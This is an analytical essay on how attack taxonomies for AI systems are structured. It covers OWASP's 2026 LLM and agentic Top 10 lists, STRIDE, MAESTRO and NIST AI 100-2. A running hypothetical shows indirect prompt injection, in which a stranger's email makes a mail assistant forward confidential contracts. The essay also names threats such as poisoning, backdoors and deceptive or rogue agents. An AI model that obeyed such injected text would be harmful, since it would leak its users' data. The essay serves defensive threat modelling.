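# Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems: how they are structured and what level of detail each one serves

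## What an attack taxonomy sorts, and the five kinds in use

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes so that people who meet the same kind of attack can call it by the same name. Computer-security researchers have built similar schemes for decades, first for flaws in operating systems and later for attacks on networks. Standards bodies, non-profits and companies now publish them for AI systems, meaning software built around a model that has learned its behaviour from data. Howard and Longstaff (1998) already complained in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* that organisations collected plenty of security information but could not combine or compare it, because each used its own terms.

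They defined an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorised result. The steps are intentional, and the system's owner has not approved the result. If an AI system leaks a file because of an ordinary bug, that is a failure rather than an attack.

### One email, five descriptions

In one hypothetical case, a company gives its staff a mail assistant, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) with permission to search a mailbox and to read and send messages. A stranger writes to one employee. Most of the message looks like a routine enquiry, but a few lines tell the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message, treats the stranger's lines as part of its instructions, finds the contracts and sends them.

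People in different roles would describe this incident differently. A developer would probably name the flaw, which is that the model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to that shared channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. A tester would name the method, indirect prompt injection. An intelligence analyst would name the attacker's aim, theft of confidential information. The architect would name a component, the mail tool that sends to any address without requiring approval. The company's lawyer would name the harm, an outsider's possession of the contracts.

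All five are right, since each picks out a different property of the same event. The property by which a scheme sorts attacks is its *axis*. Two attacks can match on one axis and differ on another. If the message had told the assistant to delete the mailbox, the attack would have used the same method but caused a different harm. The stranger could also have caused the original harm by a different method, by stealing the employee's password and fetching the contracts by hand.

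*Granularity* is how finely a scheme divides attacks. "Prompt injection" is coarser than "indirect prompt injection", which is coarser than "indirect prompt injection through the body of an email". Coarse classes contain enough cases to count, and CESNET's *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII* notes that trend graphs and summary reports do not need a detailed division. Someone writing a detection rule does need one. Launius (2018) argues in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* that an ordered scheme can serve both kinds of reader, because managers can compare the broad classes while analysts use the narrower ones.

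Schemes also differ in shape. A list records no relation between its classes. A hierarchy puts narrower classes under broader ones. A matrix combines two sets of categories. Howard and Longstaff describe one from 1984 that pairs six kinds of perpetrator, such as programmers and outside users, with six effects, such as theft of services, which gives 36 cells. Security people also use "matrix" more loosely for a table whose columns are the attacker's successive aims, with methods for each aim listed underneath. The rows usually have no meaning.

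### The terms

NIST defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system. *Risk* is a measure of how far such an event threatens someone, and is typically a function of the damage the event would do and how likely it is to occur. The threat from hostile email is much the same for every mail assistant, but the risk is high where the mailbox holds contracts and any stranger can write to it, and low where the assistant can read only the canteen menu.

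A *weakness* is a general type of flaw, and a *vulnerability* is one instance of it in one product. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that the public CWE catalogue identifies types of weakness, while a specific vulnerability in a specific product receives an identifier from another public catalogue, CVE. For example, it is a weakness that language models mix instructions with data, and a vulnerability that a particular assistant forwards contracts when a stranger tells it to. IEEE, the engineers' association, points out that a vulnerability causes damage only if an attacker has a path to it and the ability to exploit it.

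The next three terms come from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several security catalogues. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for MITRE's ATT&CK knowledge base, a *tactic* is the "why" of an attack step and a *technique* is the "how". A *procedure* is the specific way an attacker carried out the technique. In the mail case, one tactic is to get data out of the company, the technique is to make the assistant send it with its own sending tool, and the procedure is this particular message with its exact lines. A *payload* is the part of an attacker's input that produces the effect. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses the word for what an attacker gets a program to execute, but in AI testing it is more often a piece of text or an image.

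Four terms belong to AI.

- *Prompt injection* is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Vassilev and colleagues locate the opening in the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, usually the application's designer.
- A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model produce output its safety training should prevent.
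- *Data poisoning* is an attack in which the attacker controls part of the data that a model learns from. It therefore starts before the model goes into use.
- An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. The mail assistant is one.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaks, partly because the two terms classify attacks by different properties. "Prompt injection" describes how the input influences the model and "jailbreak" describes what restriction it breaks, so a single message can be both.

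### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard and Longstaff worked from incident reports that the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency-response team at Carnegie Mellon University, had received between 1989 and 1997. They took six tests from Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook on computer security. Categories should be

1. mutually exclusive: an attack that belongs in one belongs in no other;
2. exhaustive: every possible attack has a place;
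3. unambiguous: the definitions leave no doubt about the right class, whoever is classifying;
4. repeatable: a second attempt gives the same answer;
5. accepted: logical and intuitive enough for general approval;
6. useful: the result gives some insight into the field.

They added at once that a taxonomy only approximates reality, and that even a satisfactory one should be expected to fall short somewhere.

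Their review of earlier schemes shows that the tests can conflict. One scheme was a list of 24 terms, including "viruses and worms" and "logic bombs". These classes overlap because a virus may contain a logic bomb, and most real attacks would need several labels because attackers combine methods. Completing such a list would only make it unmanageably long. Other schemes sorted all attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. It is fairly easy to keep only three classes from overlapping, and many individual attacks do fit exactly one of them, but Howard and Longstaff thought that knowing the result gave an analyst very little information. The stolen contracts, for example, would be in the same class as a tapped phone line.

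They described an incident as a chain of seven parts instead of giving each attack a single label. An *attacker* uses a *tool* to exploit a *vulnerability*, performs an *action* on a *target*, gets an *unauthorised result* and so serves an *objective*. Each part has its own short list of terms. The five middle parts, which make up a single attack, have 8, 3, 11, 7 and 5 terms, so 34 terms allow 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations, although many could never occur.

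Most of the mail case fits Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy, but the tool is hard to classify. The attacker might be a corporate raider, which is their term for an employee who attacks a competitor's computers for financial gain. The vulnerability is one of design, because it would remain even if the programmers had implemented the design perfectly. The action is to copy, the target is data, the result is disclosure of information and the objective is financial gain. Among the tools, "user command" means direct input at a program's interface, which the attacker never used. "Script or program" is closer, but it means a file of commands that a machine executes, and the file here is a letter in ordinary prose. "Information exchange" covers talking people into giving things away, but the attacker didn't talk to a person. Howard and Longstaff believed that their list of tools was exhaustive, and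 it may have been at the time. CESNET cites their scheme as an example of a rigid taxonomy that becomes outdated because it cannot keep up with new types of incident.

The computer scientist Matt Bishop found a different problem in schemes for classifying vulnerabilities. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) uses a strict definition, under which a taxonomy lets one identify a thing uniquely, as biology does with species. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) sets out a new model and also tests the older schemes on the flaw that the Internet worm of 1988 exploited in fingerd, a server program that gives out information about a computer's users. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes for a name but never checked the input's length. An attacker sent 536 bytes, and the last 24 overwrote the record of where the program should continue, so the computer ran code that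 the attacker had placed in the first 512.

Bishop classified this flaw with RISOS, a 1970s study that divided operating-system flaws into seven classes. The flaw was incomplete validation of a parameter from the point of view of fingerd, a limit that a user could violate from that of the attacking program, and a failure of authorisation from that of the operating system. The labels changed again at a higher level of abstraction. Because the class depended on the analyst's point of view, the classification was neither repeatable nor exclusive. The mail assistant's flaw would cause the same disagreement. The model's developer would see no separation between instructions and data, the engineer who wrote the mail tool would see a missing confirmation step, and the administrator would see a permission that was too wide.

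To fix this, Bishop gave up exclusive classes and made the other rules stricter. Each class should rest on one property, and a yes-or-no question should decide membership. "Did a coding fault or an environmental fault cause this?" is ambiguous because the answer may be both, so it should be split into two questions. He also ruled out questions about motive, which are hard to settle and do not help anyone find the next flaw. *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006), a later report from the same university, kept the principle and arranged the conditions in a tree, so that a vulnerability can fall into several classes without ambiguity.

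A scheme can therefore fail the first test and still be useful. Overlapping classes cause problems when an analyst must choose only one and has no rule for choosing. If the analyst can answer each question separately, the set of answers can be definite even though the classes overlap. Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 sets of answers, and each vulnerability has exactly one of them.

The same dispute arises over taxonomies of AI attacks. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under four attacker goals because one technique can serve several. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, object that such overlaps can make a taxonomy less practical. They instead sort attacks into eleven types by technical method. Their taxonomy is easier to apply, but it combines six of the NIST report's entries into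 one type, "prompt injection". It therefore doesn't distinguish a message that steals contracts from one that only makes the assistant give bad answers, and a reader who needs that distinction has to record it separately.

Exclusivity matters for counting. If 60 of a team's 100 incidents involve prompt injection and 55 involve disclosure, the shares add up to 115 percent, and a pie chart of them is wrong. The team can count each axis separately or adopt a tie-break, as Howard and Longstaff did for tools. Because a toolkit contains scripts, they recorded only the most elaborate tool in use. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for incident-response teams, states that it is not exclusive. It advises organisations to exchange only the main categories and questions whether subcategories are worth the effort even inside one organisation. Poor repeatability is harder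 to work around. If two analysts label the same email differently, a rise in one class may mean only that a new analyst has joined.

### The five kinds

Bishop explained that there are many vulnerability schemes because analysts with different goals need different data, and each scheme serves its creators' community. The same is true of schemes for AI attacks. Five kinds are in common use. Well-known examples, in the order of the table, are the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, MAESTRO, NIST AI 100-2 (the report by Vassilev and colleagues), the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS. The entry counts are approximate because publishers add and merge entries with each edition, and some schemes mix axes.

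| Kind and example | Unit | Axis | Typical number of entries | Main audience | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list (OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications) | A broad problem | Type of problem, usually ranked by importance | Ten | Development leads and managers | What should we deal with first? |
| Architecture-level threat list (MAESTRO) | A threat to one part of a design | Component, layer or data flow | Fifteen to several dozen | Architects and design reviewers | Where could someone attack this design? |
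| Attacker-model taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) | A class of attack | Attacker's goal, knowledge, access and point of entry in the model's life cycle | About two dozen | Researchers, evaluators and standards writers | What does the attacker want, and what must they already know or control? |
| Payload catalogue (Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy) | An attack input, or a type of input | How the input works | Dozens of types, or thousands of single inputs | Testers | What should we try against this system? |
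| Attack-chain matrix (MITRE ATLAS) | A technique | Attacker's aim at each step | Dozens to hundreds | Incident investigators and detection engineers | What did the attacker do at each step, and how would we notice it? |

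## Setting priorities with a ranked risk list

The developers of the mail assistant can probably think of more possible problems than they have time to examine before launch. A risk list helps them decide where to start. It names a few broad problems, usually in order of importance. The best-known examples come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance. Its first well-known Top 10 was for web applications. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, points out that OWASP's documents have no legal force, but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A supplier may therefore have to answer questions about a Top 10 entry before a sale.

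The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs). The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, is for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers (OWASP, 2026).

### How a Top 10 comes about

The team behind a Top 10 list first chooses candidate risks. Practitioners vote on which matter most, and the team then ranks the candidates, keeps ten and writes an entry on each.

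How a list groups risks affects their ranking. Suppose three categories contain 900, 800 and 700 incidents. If the list's makers split the first into two categories of 450, the leading problem drops to joint third place, even though the incidents are the same. In 2026, OWASP avoided such splits by putting instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code from coding assistants under Improper Output Handling. Respan reports that OWASP thought thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain. That is sensible for a list that has to stay short, but an entry's rank then partly reflects how much OWASP has put under one heading.

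A vote mostly collects opinions that practitioners already hold. Before looking at the OWASP list, Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, wrote down the three risks he considered most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. OWASP ranks the same three highest, with the last two in the opposite order. This is one blogger's guess, but it suggests that the top of the list will hold few surprises for a specialist. The list is probably more useful for persuading others. For example, a developer who wants two weeks to restrict the assistant's permissions can point to a document that hundreds of practitioners helped to write.

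A list of ten broad entries works well for setting priorities. It fits on one slide, an executive can ask about each entry in a single meeting, and a development lead can assign each one an owner. A list of two hundred attack methods would be more precise, but few managers could say which ones were worth paying to prevent.

### The ten entries of 2026

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten risks in three rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle, and impacts at the centre. The last column of the table gives each risk's ring.

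| Entry | What goes wrong | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Entry point |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised | Impact |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output can become a damaging action | Amplifier |
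| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset, add-on or platform from outside is compromised, or is not what its supplier claims | Entry point |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the tuning of a model, sometimes leaving a backdoor that only a certain trigger activates | Entry point |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model stops the service, runs up costs or lets an attacker copy the model | Impact |
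| LLM07 Misinformation | Output is wrong or misleading, yet credible enough for a person or program to act on | Impact |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts instructions, tool descriptions or other text that the application shows to the model but not to the user | Amplifier |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the search that finds stored text by similarity of meaning | Amplifier |
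| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it, as when a browser runs it as code | Amplifier |

The full document is 122 pages long, up from 46 in the previous edition, according to the security company Citadelo. Each entry explains the risk, describes attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. Excessive Agency, for example, has three root causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Respan illustrates the first with an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it, which is close to the mail assistant's flaw. OWASP's advice for this entry, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is to give the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

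The list's order reflects an average judgement about many applications, so a team has to adapt it. Respan suggests going through all ten entries and naming the feature of one's own product that makes each risk reachable. The mail assistant is exposed to Prompt Injection because it reads strangers' messages, and to Excessive Agency because it can send mail. If it finds old mail by matching keywords rather than by meaning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses probably doesn't apply. If the company bought its model from a supplier, Supply Chain applies, and both the purchasing department and the developers need to consider it. Respan adds that if a team finds no such feature for an entry, the risk may be out of scope, or the team may have overlooked part of its product.

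A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the entries are, and an entry can fall while the problem it describes grows. Improper Output Handling came last in 2026 even though OWASP had broadened the entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the greater urgency of the entries above it. A team whose assistant writes web pages still needs to check the output, even though the risk is ranked tenth.

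### Why one attack fits several entries

The three rings show that the entries are different kinds of things. Prompt Injection is a method of attack, Excessive Agency is a design flaw, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is a harm. The stranger's email is an example of all three, because the stranger used prompt injection, the assistant could send mail without approval, and the contracts reached an outsider.

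OWASP carefully separates some neighbouring entries. In Respan's account, Improper Output Handling covers unsafe use of the output, Misinformation covers output that is wrong, and Prompt Injection covers checks on what goes into the model. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is separate from Prompt Injection because many of its attacks work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. For example, one customer's search might return another customer's documents from a shared store. These distinctions help when two entries describe similar faults, but not in the case of the email, where the entries describe different stages of one attack.

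A team using the list to decide what to work on loses nothing if two pieces of work would stop the same attack, even though overlapping entries make the list a poor taxonomy by the first of Howard and Longstaff's tests, mutual exclusivity. In the mail case, the team could filter incoming text, require approval before the assistant writes to an outside address, or keep contracts out of the assistant's reach. Each measure comes from a different entry, and if the filter misses the stranger's lines, the approval step may still catch the resulting email.

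OWASP's advice relies on this kind of overlap. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. A list limited to entry points would leave out that advice, because most of the recommended work concerns permissions and outputs.

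The defence holds as long as nobody counts. In 2026 OWASP began to count.

### Weighing the vote against incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The team then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records. The other 1,075, or 14 percent, were left out because they had too little detail.

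The vote kept three-quarters of the weight and the incidents got one quarter, because the project leads thought one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of the people doing the work. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry by "a tier" where opinion and evidence differed widely.

The vote and the incidents largely agreed on two entries near the top. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the one entry on which they fully agree, while Michael Bargury of Zenity says in a press release from OWASP (2026) that they agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that reading. The two statements may be compatible, since one entry can have the same rank on both measures while another shows the clearest rise on both.

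Prompt injection produced one of the two large disagreements, because it came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. At least ten other categories must therefore have held at least as many incidents. If each incident went into only one category, prompt injection had at most 6,639 ÷ 11, or about 603. The classifiers could not sort 1,075 records, which is more than that maximum. If many of those records were prompt injections with too little detail to recognise, prompt injection's rank by incidents could change considerably.

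The weights also leave its final position unexplained. Suppose OWASP had averaged ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would have scored

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

where a lower score is better. An entry in second place on both measures would have scored 2.0 and finished ahead of it. Sensitive Information Disclosure looks like that entry, since the two measures agree on it and it finished second. If it did rank second on both, a plain average of ranks would have put it first, so OWASP must have combined the measures in some other way.

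One possibility is that it averaged points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that prompt injection got 95 points out of 100 in the vote and 5 for incidents, while disclosure got 70 and 60. The totals are then

- prompt injection: 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5
- disclosure: 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5

and prompt injection wins. At these weights an entry stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. Here the lead is 25 points and a third of the deficit is about 18. Ranks would hide such a lead because they treat every first place alike, however large the margin.

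The project leads may instead have used their judgement. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low count, which sounds like an exception made for one entry. ReversingLabs reports that the weighted balance determined every final rank. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless prompt injection's lead in the vote was large enough to put it first by itself. The 75/25 split is not enough to determine which account is right, so anyone who relies on the exact order also needs to know which scores OWASP combined and whether anyone adjusted the result.

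### Why so few incidents count as prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In an explanation quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it says teams work hard to stop injection, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Blocked attempts harm nobody and rarely become public, so the risk looks smaller than it is. This explanation is plausible but incomplete.

An alternative explanation is that the databases file these incidents under other categories. A vulnerability database describes flaws in products. If a stranger's message can make an assistant run commands on a server, the record may describe the unsafe execution of commands and mention the message only in passing or not at all. A database of harms starts from what happened to people. Neither purpose gives much reason to organise records by how the attacker got in. OWASP's classifiers worked from those records,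 so they probably picked up the same emphasis.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. Disclosure and Misinformation, both impacts in OWASP's diagram, rank high by incidents, while Prompt Injection, an entry point, ranks low. Excessive Agency also ranks high, and OWASP defines it to include damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave, so a record of a prompt-injected assistant deleting files fits the definition. The incident ranks of two other entry points, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, would help test the explanation. If they were also unusually low, they would strengthen the case for it.

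The defense effect explains the counts in the vulnerability databases less well than those in the database of harms, where a blocked attack leaves nothing to record. A researcher can find a flaw in a product and obtain a CVE identifier for it before anyone has exploited it. If a bank filters every message to its own assistant, it prevents attacks on itself, but the flaw stays in the product and the record stays in the database. The count falls only if developers build the defense into the product and researchers then find less to report.

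Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs that practitioners now regard prompt injection as unavoidable, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Invicti, which accepts that defences have lowered prompt injection's ranking, still calls injection through images, audio and video mostly undefended. Defences strong enough to push the whole category out of the top ten would probably not leave such a gap. Sensitive Information Disclosure also ranks high by incidents, even though companies work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data.

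Practitioners may instead be overrating the risk. The count would also be low if few attackers used prompt injection or if it seldom did much damage, so a low count alone isn't enough to prove Invicti's conclusion that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working".

A small study could distinguish between these explanations by having two analysts answer three separate questions about each of a few hundred classified records: how the attacker got in, what flaw made the damage possible, and what harm followed. This is Bishop's remedy of giving each property its own question. If injection was the way in for many cases filed under Excessive Agency or Disclosure, the filing explanation would be right. If injection was rare mainly in products with strong filters, that would support the defense effect. If it was rare even in products with no filters, ranking it first would look too high.

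I expect a good part of the gap comes from how exploits are filed, because the entries overlap. An exploit that starts with an injected email and ends in stolen contracts, for example, doesn't fit neatly under any single entry. The word "clean" in OWASP's explanation is consistent with this.

### Why misinformation ranks higher by incidents

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, which Respan calls the widest gap on the list, and it finished seventh. If, hypothetically, it had ranked ninth in the vote and second by incidents, its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. The incident data can raise an entry slightly but can't move it to the top. Press accounts measure misinformation's rise from ninth place in the previous edition, but the effect of the incident data is the difference between an entry's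 place in the 2026 vote and its final place.

OWASP thinks voters underestimate the problem because they picture a person reading a chatbot's answer. Model output now also triggers tools, goes into software and authorises actions. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

That example had no attacker, so it falls outside Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack. Security practitioners may have ranked Misinformation low because they were thinking of attackers, whereas there is no reason to leave accidents out of a database of AI harms. Advait Patel, a cloud-security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, makes the more general point that the vote measures what worries practitioners, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

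Both explanations may be true, and how much weight the entry deserves depends on the reader's task. The engineer loses three hours whether or not an attacker was involved, so the development lead should treat seventh place as a serious warning. An analyst who wants to know how often people attack AI systems should exclude the accidents first.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, has also criticized the high rank of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, so reducing that agency could make the system less secure. His objection is mainly to the remedy. He recommends better feedback on what an agent does, and someone could agree with him while still believing that excessive permissions cause a large share of the damage. A risk list can't easily show that disagreement because it presents a problem and its mitigations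 together under one rank.

### The agentic list and where it begins

OWASP publishes a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it announced in December 2025. Its identifiers run from ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
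7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

Several of these closely resemble entries in the LLM list. An attacker can hijack an agent's goal through prompt injection, and both lists include supply chains. Others have no obvious counterpart. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication requires at least two agents, and a cascading failure requires several connected components through which an error can spread. The agentic list also mixes axes, since goal hijack is an effect on the agent, inter-agent communication is a part of the system, and cascading failure is a consequence.

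According to Help Net Security, the project leads limit the LLM list to models that are a component inside an application. They assign risks to the agentic list once the model is an actor, which they describe as having tools, memory that persists between sessions and effects on other systems.

A mail assistant that only summarises messages the employee pastes in is clearly a component. One that can search and send mail, keeps notes from week to week and passes tasks to a calendar agent has everything on OWASP's list, so it is clearly an actor. The assistant in the running example falls between the two, because it can search and send mail, and so cause damage elsewhere, but forgets everything between sessions. It is an actor if OWASP's description is a set of typical features, but not if it is a set of conditions that a system must meet in full.

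Excessive Agency blurs the boundary between the LLM and agentic lists, because it remains third on the LLM list although it is largely about what tools can do. Invicti notes that the entry refers readers to the agentic list for cases where the model acts in its own right. Unbounded Consumption also refers to the agentic list, since an agent caught in a loop can run up a large bill by calling itself and other services. OWASP accepts that neither list is complete alone and, according to Respan, advises reading both when an incident falls on the boundary.

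The choice of list depends on the system, not the attack. The stranger could send the same email to all three assistants. It could spoil the first assistant's summary or steal the contracts through the second. If the third saved the stranger's instructions in its notes, it might follow them again the next week, after the employee had deleted the message. An engineer who adds a sending tool or a memory moves the product towards the agentic list even if attackers do nothing different, so the team has to choose again whenever the design changes.

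A team that uses both lists also has to avoid counting the same attack twice when it adds up results. The theft of the contracts, for example, could count as Excessive Agency on one list and Tool Misuse on the other. The simplest rule for setting priorities is to start with the LLM list for any application built on a language model and add the agentic list as soon as the model can change something outside the conversation. For the second assistant, the team would use both lists and find the risk from the tool that sends mail to any address near the top of each.

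## Reviewing a design with an architecture-level threat list

The mail assistant's developers now know that its sending tool poses one of their largest risks, but they still have to decide where in the design to put a check. They can't decide that from a ranked list of ten broad problems, because the list doesn't refer to any particular design. An architecture-level threat list ties each entry to a component, layer or capability that an architect can find in the system.

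Security people call this kind of review *threat modelling*. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, describes it as a repeatable process in which a team works out what it is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it and whether the work was good enough. In practice an architect would

1. draw every component, including people, programs, data stores and outside services;
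2. draw an arrow for every flow of data between them;
3. mark each *trust boundary*, a line that data crosses between parties who don't trust each other equally, such as the public internet and a company's mailbox;
4. go through the threat list for each component and arrow, and write down every threat that applies;
5. choose a control for each threat and mark its place on the drawing.

### STRIDE, and an email that passes most of its checks

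STRIDE is a general list for the fourth step, older than any of the AI-specific ones. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a security company's blog post. The name combines the initials of six kinds of threat:

- *spoofing*: someone pretends to be another person or program;
- *tampering*: someone changes data or code without permission;
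- *repudiation*: someone denies having done something, and nobody can prove otherwise;
- *information disclosure*: someone sees data they have no right to see;
- *denial of service*: someone makes the system unavailable;
- *elevation of privilege*: someone gains rights that nobody meant to give them.

Most of these categories don't cover the stranger's email to the mail assistant. The stranger wrote under his own name, so he spoofed nobody. The message arrived exactly as he sent it. The log records every step, and the service keeps running. He never gets an account on the company's systems, and the assistant reads and sends mail with permissions it already has. Only information disclosure clearly applies, and it describes the loss of the contracts rather than how the stranger caused it. If he had told the assistant to leave a rival's offer out of its summary, a reviewer could easily go through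 all six categories without finding one that applied.

STRIDE works best when the designer can say which inputs are commands. But a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so the important trust boundary falls inside the prompt, where an ordinary diagram doesn't show it. Google's *Focus on Agents* places the critical handoff at the point where an agent's software passes user commands and passively collected material, such as a recently opened document, to the model that plans. An architect can show this boundary by labelling each arrow into the model with everyone who can influence the text it carries.

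Bishop Fox's second complaint is that an agent doesn't fit into a single category. It is at once a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and it may be a trusted insider for one process and a possibly hostile outsider for another.

Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, goes further and argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. That seems too strong. Poisoning a training set is tampering, and an experienced reviewer might classify the stranger's email as elevation of privilege, because it gets the assistant to do something the stranger could not do himself. OWASP describes this as a *confused deputy*, a program that has more rights than the person who tricks it into using them. STRIDE's categories are broad enough to cover most attacks on AI, but they are less good at helping a reviewer think of those attacks,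 which is the main reason to use a list. OWASP says that methods such as STRIDE need to be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities.

### What the AI-specific lists attach threats to

Huang's MAESTRO framework, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, groups threats by technology layer. The original version has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other applications. A team assigns the parts of its system to layers, reviews the threats for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. It then estimates likelihood and impact, plans controls, and keeps monitoring.

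Many of MAESTRO's entries repeat an attack listed in another layer. Denial of service and poisoned data each appear in four layers. This is useful because the people who run the servers and the people who prepare the data need different controls, but the list has fewer distinct attacks than entries. Prompt injection has no entry in any layer. Huang mentions it only in a later part on common agent designs, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints. A reviewer who reads only the layers would find its consequences under "Agent Goal Manipulation" and "Agent Tool Misuse", but might overlook prompt injection as a way to cause them.

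A finding "at layer 4" of MAESTRO also needs a version number, because the numbering differs between editions. In the original seven-layer version, infrastructure was layer 4. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June for open peer review, has ten layers, and the same organization's matching architecture paper, *AI Agents* (2026), places infrastructure in a domain that covers layers 1 to 3.

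OWASP attaches threats to what the agent can do. Its list has 17 numbered threats, and a reviewer reaches them through six questions.

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide for itself which steps to take? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation; T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours; T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning; T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
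| Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 Tool Misuse; T3 Privilege Compromise; T4 Resource Overload; T11 Unexpected Remote Code Execution and Code Attacks; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
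| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T13 Rogue Agents; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

Answering "no" to a question rules out a whole group of threats, so OWASP's list is the quickest to apply, as OWASP intended. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but warns that formal methods can put newcomers off, and it leaves general application threats to its other guides. Huang is one of OWASP's core contributors, so the two lists are not independent checks on each other. *Agentic Threat Modeling*, a third-party playbook, treats them as complements in its *Overview*, using MAESTRO to decide where to look and OWASP to identify the threats.

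OWASP's guide appears to have been revised, and parts of it are out of date. One passage still explains why supply chains need no new entry, although the guide now has one, T17. The guide also refers to entries in the LLM Top 10 by their 2025 numbers. LLM06 is Excessive Agency in that edition but Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition.

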